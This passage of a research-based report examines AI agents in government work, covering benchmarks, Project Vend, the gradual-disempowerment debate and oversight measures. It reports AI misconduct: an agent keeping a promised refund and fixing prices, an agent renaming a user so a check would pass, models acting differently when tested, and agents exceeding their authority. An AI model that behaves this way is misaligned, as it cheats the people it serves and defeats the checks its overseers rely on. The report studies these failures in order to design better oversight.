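The state agency that built Diella is itself at the centre of such a case. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that prosecutors have investigated 19 of the agency's tenders, together worth up to about €59 million, and allege that people chose the winners in advance and inflated the values. 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, which summarises an investigation by a network of journalists, notes that the suspect tenders do not include Diella's development and that no court has convicted the accused. The case still shows why it matters who can change a system's rules and data.

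### Virginia's regulations and the FDA's staff

The US state of Virginia uses an AI agent to review its regulations and guidance, a task that involves no individual claimant. Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered the review in July 2025. The agent looks for rules that contradict the law, repeat each other or could be shorter. Agencies decide which of its suggestions to adopt, and a change to a regulation still has to go through the state's rule-making process.

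PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, credits Virginia's use of AI agents with cutting permit times by nearly 80 per cent and finding more than $1.4 billion in annual savings, but does not say who measured either figure. Much of the improvement probably came from earlier work. Governor Youngkin had told agencies in 2022 to cut their regulatory requirements by a quarter, and they had already cut 26.8 per cent when he ordered the AI review. The state had also set up a public website that tracks permit applications. To measure what the AI contributed, someone would have to list the changes it was the first to suggest and estimate what each one saved.

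At the federal level, the FDA gave all its employees access to AI agents in December 2025. Staff can use them for tasks such as arranging meetings, helping to review new products and planning inspections. Use is voluntary, and employees still run the service and remain responsible for the FDA's decisions.

The evidence on savings is again weak. In May 2025 an FDA official said that review tasks that used to take three days had taken him minutes in an earlier AI pilot. Two months later, CNN reported that employees had seen the agency's AI assistant invent studies. Neither account gives how long a whole review takes, including checking the AI's work.

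The World Economic Forum assessed 70 government functions and rated half of them as ready for agents now, PYMNTS reports. Managing appointments, validating documents and giving the public information ranked highest. These ratings are judgements about which tasks look suitable and do not show that agents have done the work well. PYMNTS also reports that more than half of US federal agencies are planning pilots with agents, although fewer than a third have an oversight framework for them.

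### Running a vending machine

Tests can show what agents do when nobody corrects each step. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. None of these tasks is hard, but the agent has to keep doing them sensibly for months of simulated time. The score is what the business is worth at the end.

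The first results are out of date because the models are from 2024 and early 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, ending with $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. But in its worst run, Claude sold nothing. In another, it wrongly treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. An average can therefore hide the failures that would matter most in a public service.

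A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, followed in November 2025. It covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026, and later models may do better. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

Some of the profit came from behaviour that a real business could not accept. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then kept the money. In a version with competing machines, it coordinated prices with its rivals. This is less surprising given that its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, but a benefit office that scored an agent only on money saved would make the same mistake.

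### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the idea with real customers. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff put the goods on the shelves.

The shop lost money, and its value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and customers talked it into discounts. It told people to pay into an account that did not exist. It once claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

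The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. Claudius used newer models and had better tools, including a record of customers and stock. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, but it helped less than expected because it approved most of the requests for lenient treatment it received.

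Procedures helped more. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before replying. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic. Organisations have long used such procedures to prevent careless mistakes by clerks, and the result suggests that an agent's reliability depends partly on how an organisation arranges its work.

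Claudius was still easy to mislead. It was ready to agree to a contract for future onions until someone pointed out that US law bans such trades. When *The Wall Street Journal* put a version of the shop in its newsroom, journalists used forged documents to persuade the agents to give goods away, and the shop lost more than $1,000. The journalists were trying to break the system, so their test shows little about how often ordinary customers would do the same. But people also try to cheat benefit and tax offices, where more money is at stake.

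Of these tests, Project Vend came closest to having an agent run a whole organisation. It lasted for months, used real money and covered most parts of a business. However, the business was tiny, people did the physical work, and the companies behind the project could step in whenever they liked and could afford the losses.

### Office work and freelance projects

TheAgentCompany tests a wider range of office jobs. Researchers, many of them at Carnegie Mellon University, built a simulated software company with its own files, code, project plans and chat system. An agent receives one of 175 tasks and may have to ask colleagues, who are simulated by language models, for information. Each task has checkpoints, so an agent can get partial credit for unfinished work.

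In the first results, from December 2024 and now history, the best agent completed 24 per cent of tasks. By spring 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3 per cent:

| Type of work | Tasks | Completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 69 | 26 |
| Human resources | 29 | 10 |
| Project management | 28 | 11 |
| Administration | 15 | 2 |
| Data science | 14 | 2 |
| Finance | 12 | 1 |
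| Other | 8 | 1 |

Newer models would probably score much higher overall, so the totals are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The agent did better at writing software, which many people find hard, than at administration and finance, which include jobs such as filling in forms and collecting information from several people, perhaps partly because AI companies have trained their models heavily on code. The numbers for administration and finance are small, though, so a few more successes would change them a lot.

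One agent could not find the colleague it needed in the chat system, so it renamed another user to match. An automatic test that checked only for a message to someone with the right name might have accepted this as a success.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected 240 of them, including architectural drawings, video animations, games and data analysis. On average, the freelancers had spent 29 hours on each project and earned about $630. Human evaluators compared each agent's result with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

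In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 6 out of 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 9 projects, or 3.75 per cent. AI companies have since replaced these models. Agents often failed by delivering damaged files or work that was incomplete or of poor quality.

These low scores are weak evidence against using agents in a benefit office, because the index tests work that few officials do, such as designing a building or animating a film. It also leaves out projects that need discussion with the client, which is a large part of many public services. The index does show that an agent can do well on short, separate tasks and still fail to produce a finished piece of work that somebody would pay for.

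### What a long task at 50 per cent means

Another way to measure agents is by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to agents and fits a curve to the results. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that an agent will succeed half the time.

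In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. This task length is called the model's time horizon, and newer models have much longer ones. A five-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone, or run an office, for five hours.

A benefit office needs a success rate much higher than 50 per cent. If it processes 10,000 changes of address a day and gets 99 per cent right, it still sends 100 people's letters to the wrong place. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. For the same model, METR's estimate fell to 27 minutes at 80 per cent, and if the curve kept its shape, it would be about seven seconds at 99 per cent. METR's tasks cannot measure such high reliability, so the last figure is not a sensible forecast, but it shows that a result at 50 per cent is a poor guide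 to performance at 99 per cent.

Unlike claims work, METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and an automatic way to score the result. A claimant may leave out an important fact or misunderstand the question, and the office may not learn about a mistake for years.

An agent may also be much more reliable at one task, such as changing an address, than its general score suggests. A change of address takes a few minutes, and the office can write detailed instructions for it, restrict what the agent can do and test it on thousands of old cases. The office can only find out how reliable the agent is by testing it on the office's own work.

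### A hundred steps

Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to handle a complicated claim, and each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance that every step is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So nearly two thirds of claims contain at least one mistake, even though almost every step is right. For 99 per cent of claims to be free of mistakes, each step would have to be right about 99.99 per cent of the time.

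This calculation assumes that nobody checks anything until the end. Now suppose that a check follows each step and catches 90 per cent of mistakes. When it finds one, the agent repeats the step, with the same 99 per cent chance of success. The check never rejects correct work. Of the steps that pass, the share that is right is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.999

The chance that all 100 steps are right rises to about 90 per cent. The table compares this with other arrangements:

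| Arrangement | Completed claims with no mistakes | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 37% | 100 |
| Each step checked, 30% of mistakes caught | 49% | about 100 |
| Each step checked, 50% of mistakes caught | 60% | about 101 |
| Each step checked, 90% of mistakes caught | 90% | about 101 |
| One check at the end, 90% of faulty claims caught, agent starts again | 85% | about 233 |

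Early checks save work because the agent has to repeat only one step. With a single check at the end, it has to repeat the whole claim, often more than once. But checking takes work too, and a person who had to approve all 100 steps would soon stop reading them properly.

The best checks are often automatic comparisons with an independent record. Software can confirm that a payment matches the amount in the decision, or that an account belongs to the claimant. It is much harder for software to check whether the agent has understood an unusual letter from an employer, so an office could save its staff's attention for steps like that.

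Recovery also depends on being able to undo a step, and some steps, such as sending a letter, cannot be undone. Suppose 5 of the 100 steps take effect at once, so a check afterwards comes too late. In the arrangement that catches 90 per cent of mistakes, the share of claims without a mistake then falls from 90 to about 86 per cent. The office should therefore put its strongest checks before those five steps.

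In practice, mistakes are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a rule will probably misread it every time. In the extreme case, where all the steps in a claim are right or wrong together, 99 per cent of claims would contain no mistakes, compared with 37 per cent if mistakes were independent, and the other 1 per cent would be wrong at every step. But if the misread rule concerns seasonal workers, every seasonal worker may be in that 1 per cent. A second copy of the same model would be a poor check because it may misread the rule in the same way.

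Some mistakes also don't ruin the result. A shop that orders too many crisps can lower the price and carry on, which is partly why an unreliable agent could keep a shop open for months. But a person whose claim is wrongly refused has fewer ways to recover.

### What agents have done so far

The evidence covers these kinds of work:

| Work | Where | For how long | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
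| Renewing licences | Ajman | Since July 2026 | Business owners confirm requests; other offices give approvals where needed |
| Finding faults in regulations | Virginia | Since July 2025 | Agencies choose which suggestions to adopt |
| Helping staff with reviews and meetings | FDA | Since December 2025 | Employees choose when to use agents and make the decisions |
| Running a small shop | Project Vend | Several months in 2025 | Staff stocked shelves, improved the tools and could intervene |
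| Running a simulated business | Vending-Bench 2 | One simulated year | Nobody corrected the agent during a run |
| Awarding public tenders | Albania | Had not begun by November 2026 | Officials decide |

The use of agents looks most likely to spread in licence renewals and in narrow internal jobs, such as the payment checks agents do at BNY, because the facts are mostly on file, the rules are fairly clear and somebody can check the result against a record.

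Project Vend, in which an agent ran a shop for a few months, is still the longest real test of an agent in charge of several functions at once. It cannot show how an agent would cope with a change in the law, a sudden rise in claims or an organised fraud, all of which a benefit office has to expect over several years. Mira may provide better evidence after March 2027, if the UAE publishes how many requests it completes without staff, how many of those it gets wrong and how long people wait when it cannot help them.

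## What oversight would an institution run largely by AI need?

Besides deciding claims, the staff of a benefit office notice when a new rule gives strange results, hear complaints, keep working when the computers fail, and occasionally refuse to carry out an order. If AI agents took over most of the work, the office would lose these safeguards unless it deliberately replaced them.

### One mistake in ten thousand claims

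Suppose 500 officials decide a million claims a year, and 10,000 of the claims include a final payment for unused holiday. Each official has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the rule on such payments. About 25 of them will misread it and decide about 500 claims wrongly. Now suppose one AI system decides every claim and has the same 5 per cent chance of misreading the rule. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 500, but there is a 95 per cent chance that none will be wrong and a 5 per cent chance that all 10,000 will be.

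Errors that occur together because they share a cause, called correlated errors, can be harder to notice than scattered ones. When 25 officials misread a rule in different ways, two neighbours in the same situation can get different answers, and a welfare adviser who sees both letters will suspect a mistake. When one system misreads it, everyone gets the same wrong answer. But correlated errors are easier to repair, because the office can correct the system once and search its records for everyone affected. The damage therefore depends heavily on how soon somebody finds the mistake.

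An appeal may not help if a copy of the same model reviews it, and even a rival company's model may have been trained on much of the same text. Automated review can still catch a missing document or an amount in the wrong box, but a claimant who disputes what a rule means needs a reviewer who can question the rule itself.

### Appeals written by citizens' agents

Offices may soon have a strong reason to automate how they handle appeals, because citizens can use AI agents to file them. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an agent whether his house was in the right band for council tax, a British local property tax. It replied that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped it there, but he thinks it would have gone on to compare floor areas and sale prices, write an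 appeal and send it, costing him about 12 pence.

Loosemore argues that many public services stay affordable only because slow and confusing procedures put people off. AI agents can keep working through these procedures, so demand could rise sharply. He cites a dashboard by Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in Berlin, which shows that appeals over British benefits have risen by more than 60 per cent since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefits appeared. This is weak evidence that AI caused the rise, since the number of claims or the strictness of decisions may also have changed. Most of the rise also came before the current agents, which Loosemore dates to the end of 2025.

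More appeals would be partly a good thing, because many people with false debts in Australia and Michigan never objected, and an agent might have done it for them. But appeal figures would become harder to interpret. Suppose an office refuses 100,000 claims, 5,000 people appeal and 2,000 of them win. With agents, 50,000 people appeal and 5,000 win. The success rate falls from 40 to 10 per cent, which could make it look as if the office now decides better. In fact it has made the same decisions, and more than twice as many of the wrong ones have been corrected.

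Loosemore warns against adding new obstacles to keep agents out because he thinks this would start an arms race that both sides lose. He expects governments to make their rules clearer and sometimes tighter instead, and regrets that this will remove some useful grey areas. In many of those areas, an official could use discretion in a claimant's favour.

### Who could take over, and who could refuse?

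Fallback capacity is the staff, skills and records an institution needs to carry on when its system is switched off. The office with 500 officials handled about 4,000 claims each working day. If it keeps 50 of them, they can handle 400 a day, so a two-week shutdown leaves 36,000 claims waiting. The prospect of that backlog gives a manager who suspects a fault a reason to leave the system running, even if switching it off takes only a second.

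An office can lose the ability to work by hand without noticing, because nothing fails while the system works. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns of dependence that develops faster and becomes harder to reverse. There is little direct evidence on how quickly a whole office loses this ability.

Fewer staff also means fewer people who can refuse an improper order. Suppose a minister wants to delay payments in districts that voted for the opposition. In an office of 500 officials, many would have to take part, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. If agents do the work, the minister might need only a single administrator. The office could program the agents to reject unlawful instructions and record every attempt, but whoever controls the software may be able to change the program and delete the record.

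Staff are also an unreliable check, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed. Still, an order is harder to keep secret when many people have to cooperate to carry it out, rather than just one.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from single offices to whole societies. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that suddenly seizes control. Theirs needs no rebellion, because people hand over one task after another and each step seems sensible. The argument has six parts:

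1. Economies, governments and other large social systems currently serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
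4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Companies can use their wealth to influence the law, for example, and the new law can make them wealthier.
6. If several systems drift at the same time, people could lose the power to influence what happens, and eventually even to secure what they need to live.

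The argument about governments rests mostly on the second step. A state needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its police and army, so it has to keep enough of them willing. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil or other natural resources, which need less from their citizens and are often less responsive to them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies, and used AI agents in place of officials and soldiers, might be in a similar position. People could still vote, but they could no longer put pressure on the government by withholding their labour.

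The automated benefit systems provide some evidence for the fourth step. Robodebt's false debts looked like savings, and software let the department raise far more of them than compliance officers could have raised by hand. The first and second steps are harder to test, because no modern state has run without human staff. Oil states are an imperfect comparison, since many were undemocratic before they found oil.

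The sixth step is the most doubtful. It requires many institutions to fail together, and courts, elections and the press to be unable to reverse the change. Judges, journalists and auditors did eventually stop the benefit scandals, but it took years, and they were not using AI to do their own work. Kulveit and colleagues expect reviewers to depend increasingly on AI too, which would make this precedent less reassuring.

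*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of this kind of scenario, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume, openly or not, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalls while agents make frequent mistakes on unusual cases, institutions will still need people, and the third step may never fully occur.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

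They also reject the idea that human work will become unnecessary. As machines took over manual labour, factory jobs turned into monitoring machines, checking quality and handling breakdowns. They expect a growing share of jobs to similarly consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. They count on market forces to drive most of this, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be good business, and on regulation to fill the gaps.

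Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was the most cautious of four companies and had the best safety record, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and later closed or sold their projects. They give social media as a counterexample. Its harms are hard to trace to a particular product, so neither the market nor regulators have corrected them well.

Unlike the car companies, a benefit office isn't under pressure from competitors. A person who needs a housing allowance can't take her claim to another government the way a passenger who distrusts one taxi service can switch to another. A wrong refusal may also save the office money. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing for businesses with competitors than for public agencies, where nearly all the pressure has to come from law, politics and auditors.

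Their prediction of slow adoption is easier to check. They wrote in 2025 that they had seen no example of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks. The UAE's plan would be a clear counterexample if agents made the decisions, but its first federal agents mostly help staff.

### What each side says to the other

Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens once AI can replace most human labour and thought. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view of AI as a normal technology would be wrong if AI that matched top people at virtually everything arrived and spread within the next decade. They don't expect this to happen.

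*AI as Normal Technology* lists concentration of power, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance among the risks that deserve more attention. But it attributes them to people and organisations using AI for their own ends, and considers them unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. On this view, someone who can be held to account remains in charge, and the remedy is to prevent a few companies or officials from gaining too much power. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that the people in charge are under pressure too. For example, a minister who keeps costly human staff while other countries cut theirs may not stay in office.

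Jan Kulveit responds to common objections in a personal essay, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*. If he says that people will lose economic power, someone answers that the state will redistribute wealth, and if he says that the state may stop needing its citizens, someone answers that democratic culture will protect them. He thinks each answer is reasonable on its own but relies on another system that is also coming to need people less. His argument is a fair challenge to anyone who expects regulation to fill every gap, but it does not show that all the systems will weaken together.

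Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, which they think needs a separate analysis. They therefore only partly answer the argument about governments, because an important part of that argument is that soldiers and police can refuse orders.

A single office could lose most of its staff before the wider dispute is settled, and long before AI can replace people everywhere, because its work is much narrower than human work in general. The camps are quite close on this nearer question. *Common Ground* also presents the views of the people behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. They all agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including government decision-making. They would treat every AI system as possibly working against its users' intentions and limit its power accordingly.

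### Lessons from system safety

The field of system safety grew out of engineers' long experience of keeping people safe around automated aircraft and chemical plants. It treats safety as a property of a whole organisation, including its software, staff, managers and regulators. The reason is that accidents can happen while every part works as designed, which is close to what happened in the flash crash.

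In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, draws seven lessons for AI from the American engineer Nancy Leveson's work on system safety. One is to start from hazards rather than from the reliability of each component. A benefit office would first list what must not happen, such as an entitled person losing her rent money without warning. It would then work out which rules prevent this, who enforces them and how that person would learn that a rule had failed. Testing the software's accuracy covers only part of this.

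Software is so easy to change that people keep adding functions until nobody understands the whole, a problem Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Knight Capital's reuse of an old setting shows the danger. An AI agent is even more flexible, since a manager can give it a new duty by adding a sentence to its instructions. This favours using several agents with narrow duties over one that does everything.

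Dobbe also wants designers and operators to share an accurate picture of how the system behaves, and organisations to learn openly from mistakes. These ideas transfer well to public offices, but it is harder to agree there on what counts as harm. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is an accident, but people disagree about whether a strict benefit rule causes harm or saves public money. System safety can enforce a limit once somebody has chosen it, but choosing the limit is still a political decision.

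### Permissions the agent cannot change

An office can instruct an AI agent never to pay more than €1,000 without approval. It can also program the payment system to refuse any unapproved payment above that limit, whatever the agent sends. The second method is much safer because it still works if the agent misunderstands its instructions or falls for a fraud. In 2026, even AI developers' own agents exceeded their authority.

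Under the principle of least privilege, which is well established in computer security, each user or program gets access only to what its task requires. An AI agent that answers questions about housing allowances needs to read the rules, but not to change a claimant's bank details.

Limits on single actions are not enough for an agent that works quickly. If it makes 20,000 payments a day, a cap of €1,000 per payment still allows it to spend €20 million, so the institution also needs to cap the daily total. An agent that can edit bank details and another that can release payments might also together send money to a thief, though neither could do it alone. Accountants solve the same problem by separating duties between employees. Methods for controlling many agents at once are much less developed than methods for limiting one.

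Permissions also don't ensure that a decision is right. An agent that wrongly refuses a claim may be using only the access the office intended it to have.

### Approval at defined points

Since nobody can usefully approve every step an agent takes, the office has to choose in advance which steps need a person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea with the example of an agent that manages a researcher's correspondence, handling dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself, but a monthly summary could leave out a message that revealed a colleague's unpublished work.

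Baum and colleagues propose that a human supervisor write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, setting out rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. After the agent has worked within these limits, the supervisor inspects the records, including the agent's reasons for its choices, and revises the agenda. The approach follows Sheridan's account of a human supervisor, who plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. As monitoring becomes impractical, the supervisor has to put more effort into planning beforehand and learning afterwards.

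For housing allowances, the agenda might let the agent approve straightforward claims but require an official whenever the agent proposes to stop someone's income, when two records conflict, or when its refusals in one district suddenly double. The last condition matters because no single case would reveal a rise in refusals.

Baum and colleagues identify four places where such a scheme can fail. In the office, these would look roughly as follows:

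- **Specification:** the policy team forgets to cover final holiday payments.
- **Translation:** the team writes a sensible rule, but the version the agent works from means something else.
- **Compliance:** the agent does not follow the rule.
- **Inspection:** staff read the records and miss the mistake.

The paper also discusses the danger that an agenda creates an illusion of control. That danger is real, because conditions such as "ask if you are unsure" depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. An agent that confidently misreads the holiday rule will not ask. Conditions that other software can check, such as an amount or the number of refusals, are more dependable. The paper is a philosophical account and does not test whether supervisors who write such agendas prevent more harm.

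### Actions that can be undone

*AI as Normal Technology* recommends designing AI systems so that people can reverse what the systems do. For example, a benefit office could keep paying someone's allowance for a month after an AI agent decides to stop it, so that the recipient has time to object before missing a rent payment.

Delaying each stop by a month costs money. Suppose the agent stops 1,000 allowances of €400 a month and is wrong in 50 cases. An extra month of payments costs €400,000, of which €380,000 goes to people who were no longer entitled to it, or €7,600 for each person the delay protects. The office could try to recover the money, but that would create debts for people who may already have spent it. It might instead delay only the cases in which a mistake would do the most damage, such as those of families who could lose their home.

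### Autonomy in stages

An office can give an agent little authority at first and extend it as results come in. Utah's prescription pilots work this way. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations do this naturally, because they trust a system with important jobs only after it has worked well in less critical ones.

Some organisations do, but Robodebt and MiDAS went into large-scale use without that kind of proof. Managers may also skip a stage to meet a deadline or earn a bonus for fast adoption. A good record in one job may be weak evidence of ability in another. An agent that has changed 100,000 addresses correctly has given almost no evidence that it can decide whether two people are living as a couple.

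Performance can also change between stages, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check. Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently at work than in a trial. An office should therefore be able to withdraw an agent's authority as easily as it granted it. A new law, a new version of the model or an unexplained rise in complaints would each be a good reason to move the agent back a stage until someone has checked it again.

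### What an audit of 3,000 decisions can prove

To decide whether an agent is ready for the next stage, the office needs to know its error rate. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 of a million decisions at random, works out the correct answer in each case and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of drawing such a clean sample would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In a million decisions, that still allows up to 1,000 errors. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the size of the sample:

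| Decisions checked, no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Errors this allows in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Each tenfold improvement requires ten times as much checking. Checking 3,000 cases at half an hour each takes 1,500 hours, or most of a working year for one person. The largest sample would take eight or nine people a full year to check.

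Random samples are poor at finding mistakes that affect a small group. Suppose the system wrongly refuses all 500 claimants who have just left foster care. The chance that none of them is among the 3,000 sampled is 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. The auditor should also take separate samples from groups with unusual circumstances. This works only for groups that somebody has thought of, so complaints and reports from welfare advisers are still useful.

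The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she notices only half of them, a clean sample of 3,000 allows up to 2,000 errors in a million. She will miss more if she sees only the facts the agent collected. She may have to contact the claimant to find out that the agent never asked about holiday pay. Using another AI system to check the sample would be cheaper, but that system might repeat the correlated errors the audit is meant to find. AI developers already use AI to supervise some of their own systems, which makes it harder for people to verify the supervision.

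An auditor should be independent of the office and its software supplier, because otherwise she has a reason to find few problems. She should choose the cases herself, from payment records as well as the agent's log, and be free to publish what she finds. Her findings apply only to the version of the system she tested and the kinds of claims it received at the time.

### A tested way to stop

A trading firm can usually protect itself by halting all orders, but a benefit office that halts everything leaves people without money for food. The office needs what engineers call a fail-safe, a simple, predefined action that the system falls back on when it malfunctions. For an allowance, that could mean repeating last month's payment and suspending all new refusals. Some people would be overpaid for a while, but nobody would suddenly lose their income.

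This also makes fallback capacity cheaper. If existing payments continue automatically, staff need to handle only urgent claims. In the office that receives 4,000 claims a day, the remaining 50 officials could keep up if no more than one claim in ten was urgent.

Those officials need regular practice, and the office can give it to them by sending them a random tenth of ordinary claims all year. This also lets the office continuously compare decisions by people with decisions by agents. If the two groups of claimants start to get noticeably different results, the office can investigate the difference. The comparison works only if the officials cannot see what the agent would have decided.

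The office should also rehearse shutting down the agents. Knight Capital had no written procedure for shutting its system down. Once a year the office could switch the agents off for a day without warning most of the staff, and measure how long the shutdown takes and how many urgent claims the staff settle. The staff may find that they cannot understand the records without the agents, or that the only person who knew the procedure has left.

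All this costs money every year and seems wasteful until something fails. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such preparation over extraordinary restrictions on AI. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic and regard most limits on AI as stopgaps, because competition keeps pushing institutions to remove them. In a benefit office, the pressure would probably come at budget time, when cutting 50 officials whose work agents could do would look like an obvious saving.

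### How many agencies have these arrangements?

Surveys suggest that many agencies adopt AI before they have decided how to oversee it. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). It found that 37 per cent had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes, while 21 per cent had a strategy for it. That survey predates today's AI agents, but the more recent figures that PYMNTS reported for US federal agencies show a similar gap between plans for agents and oversight of them.

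An agency may have a written strategy or framework and do little to carry it out. Neither survey's figures show how many agencies enforce an agent's permissions from outside, audit a random sample of decisions, or have ever switched a system off to test whether staff could work without it.
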